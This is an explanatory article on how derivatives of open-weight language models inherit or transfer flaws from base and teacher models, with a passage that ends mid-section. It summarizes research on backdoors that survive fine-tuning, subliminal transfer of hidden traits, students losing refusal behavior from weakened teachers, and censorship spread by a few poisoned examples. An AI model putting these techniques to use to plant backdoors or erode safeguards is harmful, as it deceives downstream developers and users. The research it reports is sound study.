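# How Fine-Tuned Derivatives of Open-Weight AI Models Inherit the Flaws of Their Base Model

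## How one released model becomes the base of many others

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known open-weight language models. Training a comparable model from scratch costs more than most companies or universities can spend, so people start from a published one. They train it further on court rulings or programming problems, shrink it to fit on a laptop, or blend it with a second model, and many then publish the result. The new model is called a derivative. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on relations with China, reports that by March 2026 the Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

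People make derivatives to get the original model's abilities cheaply, but they can also get its defects. A flaw is inherited if the derivative has it because the base model had it. The derivative's maker may not know about the flaw.

### What a developer releases

A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, units such as a word or part of a word. A language model then computes the probability of each possible next token, mostly by multiplying and adding. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them.

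The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of general text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max, according to Luong. A model that has only been pretrained continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer teaches it to do so in post-training, by training it on sample conversations or by letting it produce answers and reinforcing those that score well. Post-training shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how it works through a problem.

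The developer can then keep the model closed, storing the weights on its own machines and selling access, or publish the weights. Luong notes that most "open" models are only open-weight, meaning the developer releases the weights but not the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can test how it behaves but cannot look up which documents produced the behavior.

### Ways of making a derivative

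*Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide for people who upload models, lists four kinds of derivative: fine-tunes, adapters, quantized versions and merges. Distillation is a borderline case and is not on the list, since it copies none of the teacher model's weights.

| Method | What the maker copies | What changes | What the maker must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, as a starting point, and usually the tokenizer | Potentially every weight | The base weights, training data, and hardware that can update the whole model |
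| Adapter | Nothing, if the maker publishes the adapter alone | The base stays fixed; training fills a small set of added weights | The base weights, training data, and much less memory |
| Quantization | Every weight, in rounded form | Precision and file size | The weights only |
| Merging | A mixture of the parents' weights | Each weight becomes a combination of its counterparts | The weights of two or more compatible models |
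| Distillation | The teacher's answers | The student's weights | Access to the teacher's outputs, and a student to train |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it starts from the published values and is short compared with pretraining, so most weights typically end up close to where they began. The effect on performance can still be large. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe training a 7B model released by DeepSeek with reinforcement learning alone, first on mathematics problems and then on programming problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 55.5% to 69.0%.

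An adapter modifies a model's behavior without changing the base model's weights. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual type, the maker freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. The resulting file is small, but it only works with the base model. Thinking Machines' function *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, for example, requires both the adapter's files and the base model to build a complete model. For the same reason, the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) treat the exact version of the base as critical documentation for anyone releasing an adapter. The maker can also add *BA* into *W* permanently and publish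 the sum. The download is then much larger, but the published model no longer depends on anyone else continuing to host the base.

Quantization shrinks a model without any training. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, and a quantized version stores them at eight, four or even two. In a simple scheme, the maker picks a scale *s* for a block of weights and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* that brings *s* × *q* closest to *w*. The result is the same model with rounding errors, and anyone with the files and an ordinary computer can usually produce it.

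Merging needs no training data either. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two models, which must share an architecture and, in practice, usually a base model. Hugging Face's example of a merge combines two 7B models from different users. A merged model can inherit a flaw from either original, though averaging may also dilute it.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The 7B model that NVIDIA's researchers started from was made this way. According to NVIDIA's model catalog, DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning generated by the far larger DeepSeek-R1. The student is an ordinary derivative of the Qwen model, since its weights began as Qwen's. Its relation to R1 is harder to classify because it has R1's patterns of reasoning but none of its weights. A closed model can also serve as a teacher,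 since the teacher's weights never have to leave their owner's servers. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which formal distillation counts as descent, but training on text that another model generated does not by itself. Other definitions could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "base model"

The term "base model" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. In Luong's glossary, it means the pretrained version of a model, before any fine-tuning or safety training. Hugging Face uses it for whatever model a developer started from, and its example, Zephyr-7b-beta, is already a chat model. Both meanings appear on the page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B*, a model that coordinates other models and tools. The written details give the base as Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to chat, while the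 family tree gives it as Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained-only version from which Alibaba made Qwen3-8B.

A derivative of the chat version can inherit habits that Alibaba introduced in post-training, but a derivative of the pretrained-only version can't inherit them through its weights. Hugging Face's definition of "base model" therefore suits the study of inheritance. It means the released model a derivative starts from, whether or not that was already a chat model. A model with no training after pretraining is called "pretrained-only" here.

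### One lineage, from Alibaba to a home computer

A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its weights descend. One chain begins with Qwen2.5-14B, a pretrained-only model from Alibaba with about 14 billion weights. In July 2025 NVIDIA released a family of reasoning models in four sizes. Its page for *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B* lists a Qwen2.5 model as the starting point for each size, with Qwen2.5-14B as the base of the 14B version. NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The data included five million answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science, all generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The Nemotron models' weights therefore descend from Qwen, and much of their reasoning style comes from DeepSeek, but their names mention neither.

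TensorBlock, a company that builds tools for running models, then quantized the 14B version without further training, producing twelve files of different precision. The files range from 5.8 to 15.7 gigabytes, whereas the model would fill roughly 30 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. On its page for the files, *nvidia/OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B*, TensorBlock warns of significant quality loss in the smallest and recommends one of 9 gigabytes. The family tree on that page still shows Qwen2.5-14B at the root.

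Someone who runs the 9-gigabyte file at home is using weights that Alibaba trained, NVIDIA altered and TensorBlock rounded. If Alibaba's pretraining left a defect in those weights, the later steps could have removed it only by accident, because NVIDIA was training for better reasoning and TensorBlock was saving memory.

Users can learn little about a model's ancestry from its publisher's brand. Chang and colleagues sorted 46 Nemotron models by their documented ancestry and found that 27 began from Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from NVIDIA's own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found sprawling family trees of models built from other models across the site.

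### Three kinds of flaw

Tokenizer defects are in the procedure that splits text into tokens, not in the weights. Makers of derivatives seldom replace the tokenizer, because the base model learned its weights for one particular numbering of tokens. One example of a defect is a token in the vocabulary that almost never occurred in the training text. The model never learned what to do with it, so a user who types that string may get nonsense back.

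Models built on a base model may inherit its dispositions, which are tendencies to behave a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users or avoiding a topic. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give the example of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Earlier research had found that BERT appears to encode an Anglocentric perspective by default, which could carry over into whatever people build on it.

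Implanted behaviors are those that someone deliberately trained into a model. The best-studied type is the backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. In 2020 Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig showed that an attacker can alter pretrained weights so that a backdoor survives a later user's fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues cite this experiment and two later ones to argue that a new publisher's label or a new round of training does not by itself show that a model is free of earlier traits. They do not conclude that every trait survives every modification.

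### The homogenization argument of 2021

The concern that many models could inherit one model's defects predates the Qwen and Nemotron models. It comes from "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models," a paper by Bommasani and colleagues, more than a hundred authors at Stanford University. The paper coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It describes growing homogenization in the field. From the 1990s on, different applications came to share a learning algorithm, and after about 2010 many also shared a network design. With foundation models, they began to share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all leading language systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT and T5. An improvement to one of these could benefit the whole field, but a defect could also become what the paper calls a single point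 of failure.

Their second premise is what they call emergence. A foundation model's behavior arises from training and is not written by hand, so when others start to build on the model, even its developer does not know all the ways it fails. Adaptation is also usually light work compared with the original training, and they expect the foundation model's internal properties to determine much of the harm that users eventually meet. They therefore write that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models."

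That sentence is stronger than the support they give for it. Elsewhere in the same report they write that AI systems *might* inherit the same biases, and their claim about light adaptation is a forecast, not a measured result. They also distinguish bias inside the foundation model, which stays latent until someone adapts the model, from the harm a particular application causes, and they call tracing one to the other both crucial and challenging. Some of the research they cite suggests that compressing a model amplifies its biases, in which case a derivative could be more biased than its base. The argument explains how flaws can spread, but experiments are needed to find out how many do. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) addressed part of that question by testing whether systems that share a foundation model produce more uniform outcomes for the people they judge.

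The 2021 argument covered both closed and open models. GPT-3, one of its main examples, ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could replace a flawed model for all its customers at once. The developer of an open model can't do this, because every download is a separate copy. If Alibaba published a corrected Qwen2.5-14B, NVIDIA's model wouldn't change until somebody repeated the fine-tuning on the new version, and TensorBlock's twelve files wouldn't change until somebody then quantized the result.

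Recalling a model, as one recalls a car or a medicine, would mean stopping its distribution, finding its copies and derivatives, warning their users, and removing or repairing what they run. Copies are easy to make, and nobody has to register them. A private Hugging Face user, ljsysfurry, hosts a complete backup of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model in the repository *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, along with an adapter trained on a 260,000-word Chinese novel. If DeepSeek took down its original, that backup would remain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of how several governments treat open-weight AI, says flatly that released models cannot be recalled. This is hard to dispute for files on private disks. It is less clear how much of a model's use depends on such files and how much runs through a few large hosts that could act on a warning.

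## When a flaw in a derivative counts as inherited

A flaw in a derivative counts as inherited if the derivative would lack it had the same fine-tuning started from a base model without the flaw. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model on court rulings, and both the original and the derivative flatter their users. The flattery is inherited if it came from Qwen's weights, but not if fine-tuning on the rulings would have produced it in any model.

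The same idea can be written as a subtraction. Let *B* be the base model, *F* the fine-tuning with all its data and settings, and *F*(*B*) the derivative. Let *C* be a clean base, identical to *B* except that it lacks the flaw, and let *r* be the share of test questions on which a model shows the flaw. The inherited part is then *r*(*F*(*B*)) − *r*(*F*(*C*)), so a flaw can be partly inherited. *C* almost never exists, because nobody can retrain a model like Qwen to lack one habit and stay otherwise the same. Researchers therefore have to approximate the clean base with controls.

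### Resemblance without inheritance

Two models that share no weights can produce the same false claim if their developers pretrained them on much the same web pages. If a derivative of one model produces the same false claim as the other model, the match is therefore not evidence for or against descent.

Fine-tuning can also add a flaw that the base model never had. In simple cases, testing the base model before fine-tuning shows whether the flaw was already there. Attribution is harder when the base model has a mild form of the flaw and the new data strengthens it, because only part of the resulting flaw comes from the base model.

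Under this definition, a flaw that the base model already had doesn't count as inherited if the fine-tuning data would have taught it anyway. This looks odd, but it is useful to someone deciding what to repair, since switching to a base without the flaw would not remove it from the derivative.

A flaw that fine-tuning has only suppressed can be mistaken for one it has removed. Fine-tuning may teach a model to behave well on the inputs its maker thought of, while other inputs or a little more training can still bring the old behavior back. Test results also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors, all on politically sensitive Chinese topics, and translated them. R1 censored 99.6% of the Chinese versions but only 61.2% of the Farsi ones. A low rate of flawed answers on one test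 is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is gone. A better check is to give the same further training to the derivative and to a comparable model whose base never had the flaw. If the flaw appears only in the derivative, the derivative's weights still contained it.

### Retention rates and the controls they need

The retention rate is the share of a base model's flawed behavior still present after fine-tuning. Its simplest form is *r*(*F*(*B*)) divided by *r*(*B*). This ratio is easy to compute but can be misleading, because it counts any flawed behavior that fine-tuning added as inherited from the base.

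Two controls help show whether a derivative inherited a flaw from its base. One is to run the same fine-tuning on an unrelated base, which shows how much of the flaw the new data produces by itself. The other is to test sibling derivatives, which are models fine-tuned from the same base on different data. If the flaw appears in siblings that have nothing else in common, the base is the likely source.

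| Model (invented example) | Flattering answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Base P | 40 |
| P fine-tuned on court rulings | 30 |
| P fine-tuned on programming problems (sibling) | 32 |
| Unrelated base Q | 10 |
| Q fine-tuned on the same court rulings | 14 |

The simple retention rate is 30/40, or 75%. But Q also flatters in 14 answers after the same training, and before it P flattered in only 30 more answers than Q. The corrected rate is therefore (30 − 14)/(40 − 10), or about 53%. The sibling's count of 32 is also consistent with inheritance, since P's flattery survived training unrelated to law as well. If Q had flattered in 29 answers after fine-tuning, the corrected rate would have been about 3%, while the simple rate would still have been 75%.

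Even the corrected figure is rough. With 100 questions per model, the 16-answer gap between the two legal models has a margin of error of about 11 answers either way. Q is also a poor substitute for a version of P without the flattery, because it differs from P in many other ways and may respond differently to the same data. Using several unrelated bases would help.

DeepSeek's R1 and its general-purpose model V3 are a real pair of siblings, since the company built both on the same pretrained-only model. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, which suggests that much of R1's behavior came from its later training. But they chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

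### Distilled models have two ancestors

Distillation complicates the definition because a student such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets its initial weights from one model, Qwen, and its fine-tuning data from another, R1. A flaw in the student is inherited in the strict sense only if replacing the Qwen model with a clean base, while keeping R1's answers, would remove it. Researchers usually describe a flaw as transferred if it comes from the teacher, meaning that replacing R1 with a clean teacher, while keeping the Qwen model, would remove it.

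The control for transfer is a second student with the same starting weights and the same prompts, trained on answers from a different source. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model identified itself as GPT in 70.5% of samples after fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4o. The same model did so in 45.5% of samples after fine-tuning on answers written by people, so only about 25 points are attributable to the teacher. Answers by Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger effect, leading the model to call itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, against 2.8% in the human-written control. Answers by DeepSeek-V3 led to little transfer.

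A student model might copy its teacher's name from the tone of the teacher's answers. More strangely, a student can also pick up a trait from training data that seems to contain no sign of it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student developed a preference for owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written-out reasoning, and when the researchers had fine-tuned the preference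 into the teacher instead of instructing it. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about that last condition. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The core of the argument is short for a single small step with squared error.

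Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training the teacher to love owls changes its weights by a small amount *δ*. On any input *x*, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jδ*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. To reduce that difference, the student takes a step of *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with *δ* is *η*‖*Jδ*‖², which can't be negative because *η* is positive. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the output on *x*.

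The argument holds whatever *x* is about, including numbers, provided that the teacher's preference for owls changes its output on *x* at least slightly. It does require the teacher and student to start from the same weights, because *δ* is a change to those particular weights. In a network with different weights, the same change would have some other effect, and most of the difference between the two models' outputs would have nothing to do with owls. The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far, and it does not rule out transfer between unrelated models by some other route.

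Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers installs a similar pattern in the student. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Vectors from one open model, OLMo, did not help OLMo predict numbers written by another, Qwen, which fits the idea that the signal is specific to a model.

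### How much a shared base matters

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required, because only then do the same internal structures link a bias to the same small shifts in output. Later experiments support a weaker claim, because a preference also reached an unrelated model, though only faintly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, all written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite in 57 to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

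Tang and colleagues tested the question more systematically with small Pythia models that had only been pretrained. They counted a student as affected if it favored the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and among them the median gain in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer through numbers can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one.

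A student model can also pick up abilities this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A control student, trained on the unmodified model's answers, stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored about the same as its own control, 9.5% against 9.3%.

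The shared-base pattern has two exceptions. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferences crossed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. They also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for all possible next tokens at each step. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and among their small Pythia models a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Much of this signal seems to come from the probabilities of the animal words, which the student receives even if no animal appears in the text. Anyone can get these probabilities by running an open-weight teacher, whereas a closed model's owner can withhold them.

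### Putting a number on transfer

A preference for a particular animal is harmless, so a harmful trait makes a better test of the risk. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal activations to varying degrees. They used each weakened model as a teacher, collecting its answers to harmless prompts and training a student on them. The student began as an unaltered copy of the same model. They trained a control student on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

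Their transfer ratio has the same form as the corrected retention rate. The numerator is the student's rate of unsafe answers minus the control student's. The denominator is the weakened teacher's rate minus the unaltered teacher's. A ratio of zero means no transfer, and a ratio of one means the student changed as much as its teacher did.

For Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of 100 harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student gave unsafe answers to 60%, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio of the student's excess over the control to the teacher's increase is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama 2's students stayed about as safe as the control until the teacher was severely weakened, and the ratio then reached 0.25 to 0.32. The 0.32 figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's output had become incoherent.

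A student can thus lose much of its caution by training on answers to harmless questions. The effect may not be entirely subliminal, because a weakened teacher may also give fewer warnings in those answers, and a student could learn this from their visible content. The experiment also used only one automated judge and models of about seven billion parameters. Every student had the same base as its teacher, so the ratio of 0.61 can't be applied to a student from another family.

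### Censorship in DeepSeek's students

Many companies want to train on the answers of Chinese models without picking up their political censorship. Two studies address that concern, and both used student models whose weights did not come from the teacher model.

DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from R1, four on Qwen bases and two on Llama bases, using about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. They counted an answer as censored if it was a refusal or a stock statement in praise of Chinese policy. Each distilled model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of its answers, and most of these cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The study did not run the prompts on the original Qwen and Llama models, so it can't show whether R1 caused these cases. The count would also miss an answer that engages with a question but plays down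 the facts.

The other study comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customized models for banks and other regulated businesses. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to help train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in financial reasoning. They then compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The pairs help distinguish a reluctance to discuss Chinese famines from a reluctance to discuss famines in general, and the scores can reflect softened answers as well as refusals.

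On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, DeepSeek's answers scored 45.45 points higher for censorship on the Chinese subject than on its match. The gap was 0.43 points for the original OpenAI model, −1.39 for the version CTGT trained with DeepSeek's help, and 0.26 for the version CTGT trained by having the OpenAI model correct itself. Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 points, while the gaps for the three versions of the OpenAI model were between 2.58 and 3.94. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that the censorship had transferred.

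However, DeepSeek contributed only hints to the OpenAI model's training. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explained the method in *Show HN*, which he posted on the forum Hacker News as cgorlla. When the student made a mistake in a financial problem, the team inserted a hint at that point and trained on roughly the next 100 tokens of the student's own corrected reasoning. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's summary of the study, the student trained on a few hundred examples in most stages, and none of them involved sensitive Chinese subjects. The result therefore provides little evidence about the more common practice of training on a teacher's complete answers, and none about training on its token probabilities.

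CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells distilled models, and its report promotes the finance model's scores and low running costs alongside the censorship results. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese models, that the company has been in touch with US officials, and that the study covers a single pairing of models. CTGT published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the work. The article's headline goes further than the evidence, because the student model came from OpenAI and never had DeepSeek's censorship to undo. Models fine-tuned directly from Chinese weights, however, start with whatever censorship those weights contain.

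### Topic or shared base?

Some of Gorlla's readers objected that the result was obvious, because data about finance could hardly teach a model to avoid Tiananmen. The test was still worth running because subliminal learning can transmit traits through unrelated data. But CTGT's student had a different base model from its teacher and also wasn't trained on the sensitive topic, so the null result doesn't establish which of the two protected it.

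Naseh and colleagues partly separated the effect of the training data from that of the base model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, adding between zero and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the fine-tuned model censored 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan (95.5%). With 10 added, it censored 82%. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so ordinary performance testing would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects not covered by the added examples.

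| Student | Same base as the teacher? | Trait visible in the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on a cat-loving Qwen's numbers | Yes | No | Names the cat in 57–80% of answers |
| Llama trained on the same numbers | No | No | Names the cat in a few percent |
| Konig and colleagues' Qwen student | Yes | Harmless prompts only | Transfer ratio up to 0.61 |
| DeepSeek's six R1 students | No | Unknown, probably rare | Censor 0.15–0.30% of prompts |
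| Qwen given 30 censored answers by R1 | No | Yes | Censors 95.5% of Taiwan prompts |
| CTGT's GPT-OSS-120B | No | No | No detectable transfer |

The topic of the training data seems to matter more than a shared base. A few examples of the behavior were enough to pass it on without a shared base. A shared base matters most when the data contains no such examples, because it lets a hidden signal in the data pass on some of the behavior. If so, the two censorship studies are compatible. DeepSeek has not published its 800,000 samples, but Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped in, which would explain the handful of refusals about Tiananmen.

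Nobody has yet run an experiment that isolates the effect of a shared base on the transfer of censorship. It would need a student that starts from the same pretrained-only weights as V4 Flash and trains only on V4 Flash's answers about finance, and a control student trained on answers from an uncensored source. Gorlla says that CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, but that pair would again have different bases unless the teacher also descends from the student's base. A Qwen student may also censor some answers before it trains on the teacher's answers, so without a control CTGT could mistake censorship inherited from Qwen for censorship learned from the teacher.

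## Why fine-tuning leaves much of a model unchanged

A bank that fine-tunes a Qwen model on financial problems doesn't train it on questions about Tiananmen, so the new data doesn't directly correct the model's answers on that subject. Those answers could still change as a side effect. How likely this is depends on how much training on one kind of input changes a model's responses to another. This effect can be calculated exactly for a linear model, which is far simpler than a language model.

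### The derivation in a linear model

A linear model is a list of weights *w*. It takes an input *x*, a list of numbers of the same length, and outputs *w*·*x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. In fine-tuning, each training input *x*ᵢ comes with a desired output *y*ᵢ, and the model's error is *e*ᵢ = *w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ. Plain gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights at each step by

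−*η* Σ *e*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *η* is the learning rate. Each update is a sum of training inputs, every one multiplied by some number, and so is the total of all the updates. Now take an input *u* that is orthogonal to every training input, meaning that *u*·*x*ᵢ = 0 for each *i*. The total change in the weights then has a product of zero with *u*. The model's output on *u* is exactly what it was before fine-tuning, however long the training lasts.

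Suppose an input has three entries, which record how much a text concerns law, finance and Chinese politics. If no fine-tuning text concerns Chinese politics, the third entry is always zero, so the weight on that entry never changes and any flaw in it remains.

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly regardless of the data. In its common form, it multiplies the weights by 1 − *ηλ* at each step, where *λ* is the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.999999, so about 99% of the response to *u* remains after 10,000 steps. Even at ten times the learning rate, about 90% would remain. Weight decay at these settings therefore removes little of what training on the new data doesn't change.

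*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to a model with two linear layers. The first layer turns the input into features, and the second, called the head, combines the features into an answer. The updates to the first layer are again sums of training inputs, so the features of an orthogonal input *u* don't change. But all inputs share the head, which does change, so the model's answer on *u* can still shift. The researchers also compared full fine-tuning with training the head alone on ten sets of images. Full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on images like those in the training data (85% against 83%) and less accurate on images of a different kind (59% against 66%). Fine-tuning can therefore alter the effect of a part of the model it leaves unchanged, because it changes the parts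 around it.

### Where real networks depart from the linear case

The inputs to a language model are never perfectly orthogonal. A question about Tiananmen and a question about bond yields share grammar, common words and chat format, and the model represents them with overlapping activations. When *u* overlaps with the training inputs, one training step changes the output on *u* by −*η* Σ *e*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*u*). A small overlap produces a small change, but changes in the same direction can add up over thousands of steps.

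Most developers use an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. For example, with a single training input *x* = (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the weights along *x* and doesn't change the output on the orthogonal input *u* = (0.1, −1). Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). The product of that direction with *u* is −0.9, so the output on *u* changes. A weight whose gradient is always exactly zero still doesn't move, except through weight decay. This matters for tokens that never occur in the new data.

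The third departure is that language models are nonlinear and have many layers. Training changes the weights of each layer and therefore the inputs to the next, so two inputs that were orthogonal at the start may not stay orthogonal. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) similarly argues that, in models with a learned set of features, full fine-tuning can rotate those features, so a fixed division between the learned directions and everything orthogonal to them need not hold throughout training. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports simulations with small nonlinear networks in which full fine-tuning distorted the pretrained features from the beginning. The paper measured this by refitting the output weights after fine-tuning and then testing the network on its original task, so changes to the output weights could not account for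 the errors.

The linear result is therefore only a tendency in real networks. Fine-tuning changes a model most on inputs that resemble the new data and usually less on others, but any particular flaw may or may not remain.

### Why a small adapter can have a large effect

Adapters limit the change differently. With a LoRA adapter, a layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. In the earlier example of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, the adapter holds less than one percent as many numbers as *W*. The product *Ax* consists of 16 numbers, one for each row of *A*. If *x* is orthogonal to all 16 rows, *Ax* is zero and the layer's output is still *Wx*.

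This holds with any optimizer, because it depends only on the shape of *A*. The inputs orthogonal to the rows of *A* fill 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random input would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in the other 16. But training turns the rows of *A* toward directions that matter for the new task, and ordinary inputs may have a large component in those directions. Adapters in earlier layers may also have changed *x* before it reaches this layer.

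Changing so few numbers can still transform a model's behavior. In *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) adapted GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries. Adapters of rank 1 on two types of weight matrix reached 73.4% accuracy, and adapters of rank 64 reached 73.5%. They then examined one matrix in the middle of the network. At rank 4, the update was about a ninth of the size of the original matrix (6.91 against 61.95, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries). In the directions where the update acted, however, the original matrix had a strength of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong. Hu and colleagues suggest that the adapter amplified features that GPT-3 had already learned but barely used.

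An extreme example is *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, in which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) and left the rest of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct frozen. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, though the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper also cites another team's score of 88.2% for the model before this training. The gain is clearer on harder tests. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

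Twenty-six bytes are too few to store a method for solving equations, so the training must have made better use of abilities the model already had. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Supervised training of 13 numbers on sample solutions brought the model to only 83% on GSM8K. They argue that this is because supervised training makes a model absorb every detail of the sample text, relevant or not, whereas reinforcement learning only signals which answers were right.

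The size of an update does not reliably predict its effect. A small adapter can change a model's behavior across a wide range of tasks. Even a large change in behavior can leave nearly all of the model's internal mechanisms in place, including any flaws in them.

### The wrapper hypothesis

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behavior, which they called a "wrapper", around a model's old abilities. They trained small models on artificial tasks, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the new data, *b* always occurred exactly one more time than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* as before and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the models seemed to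 have lost the ability to count *a*, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it and made the models worse at the new task.

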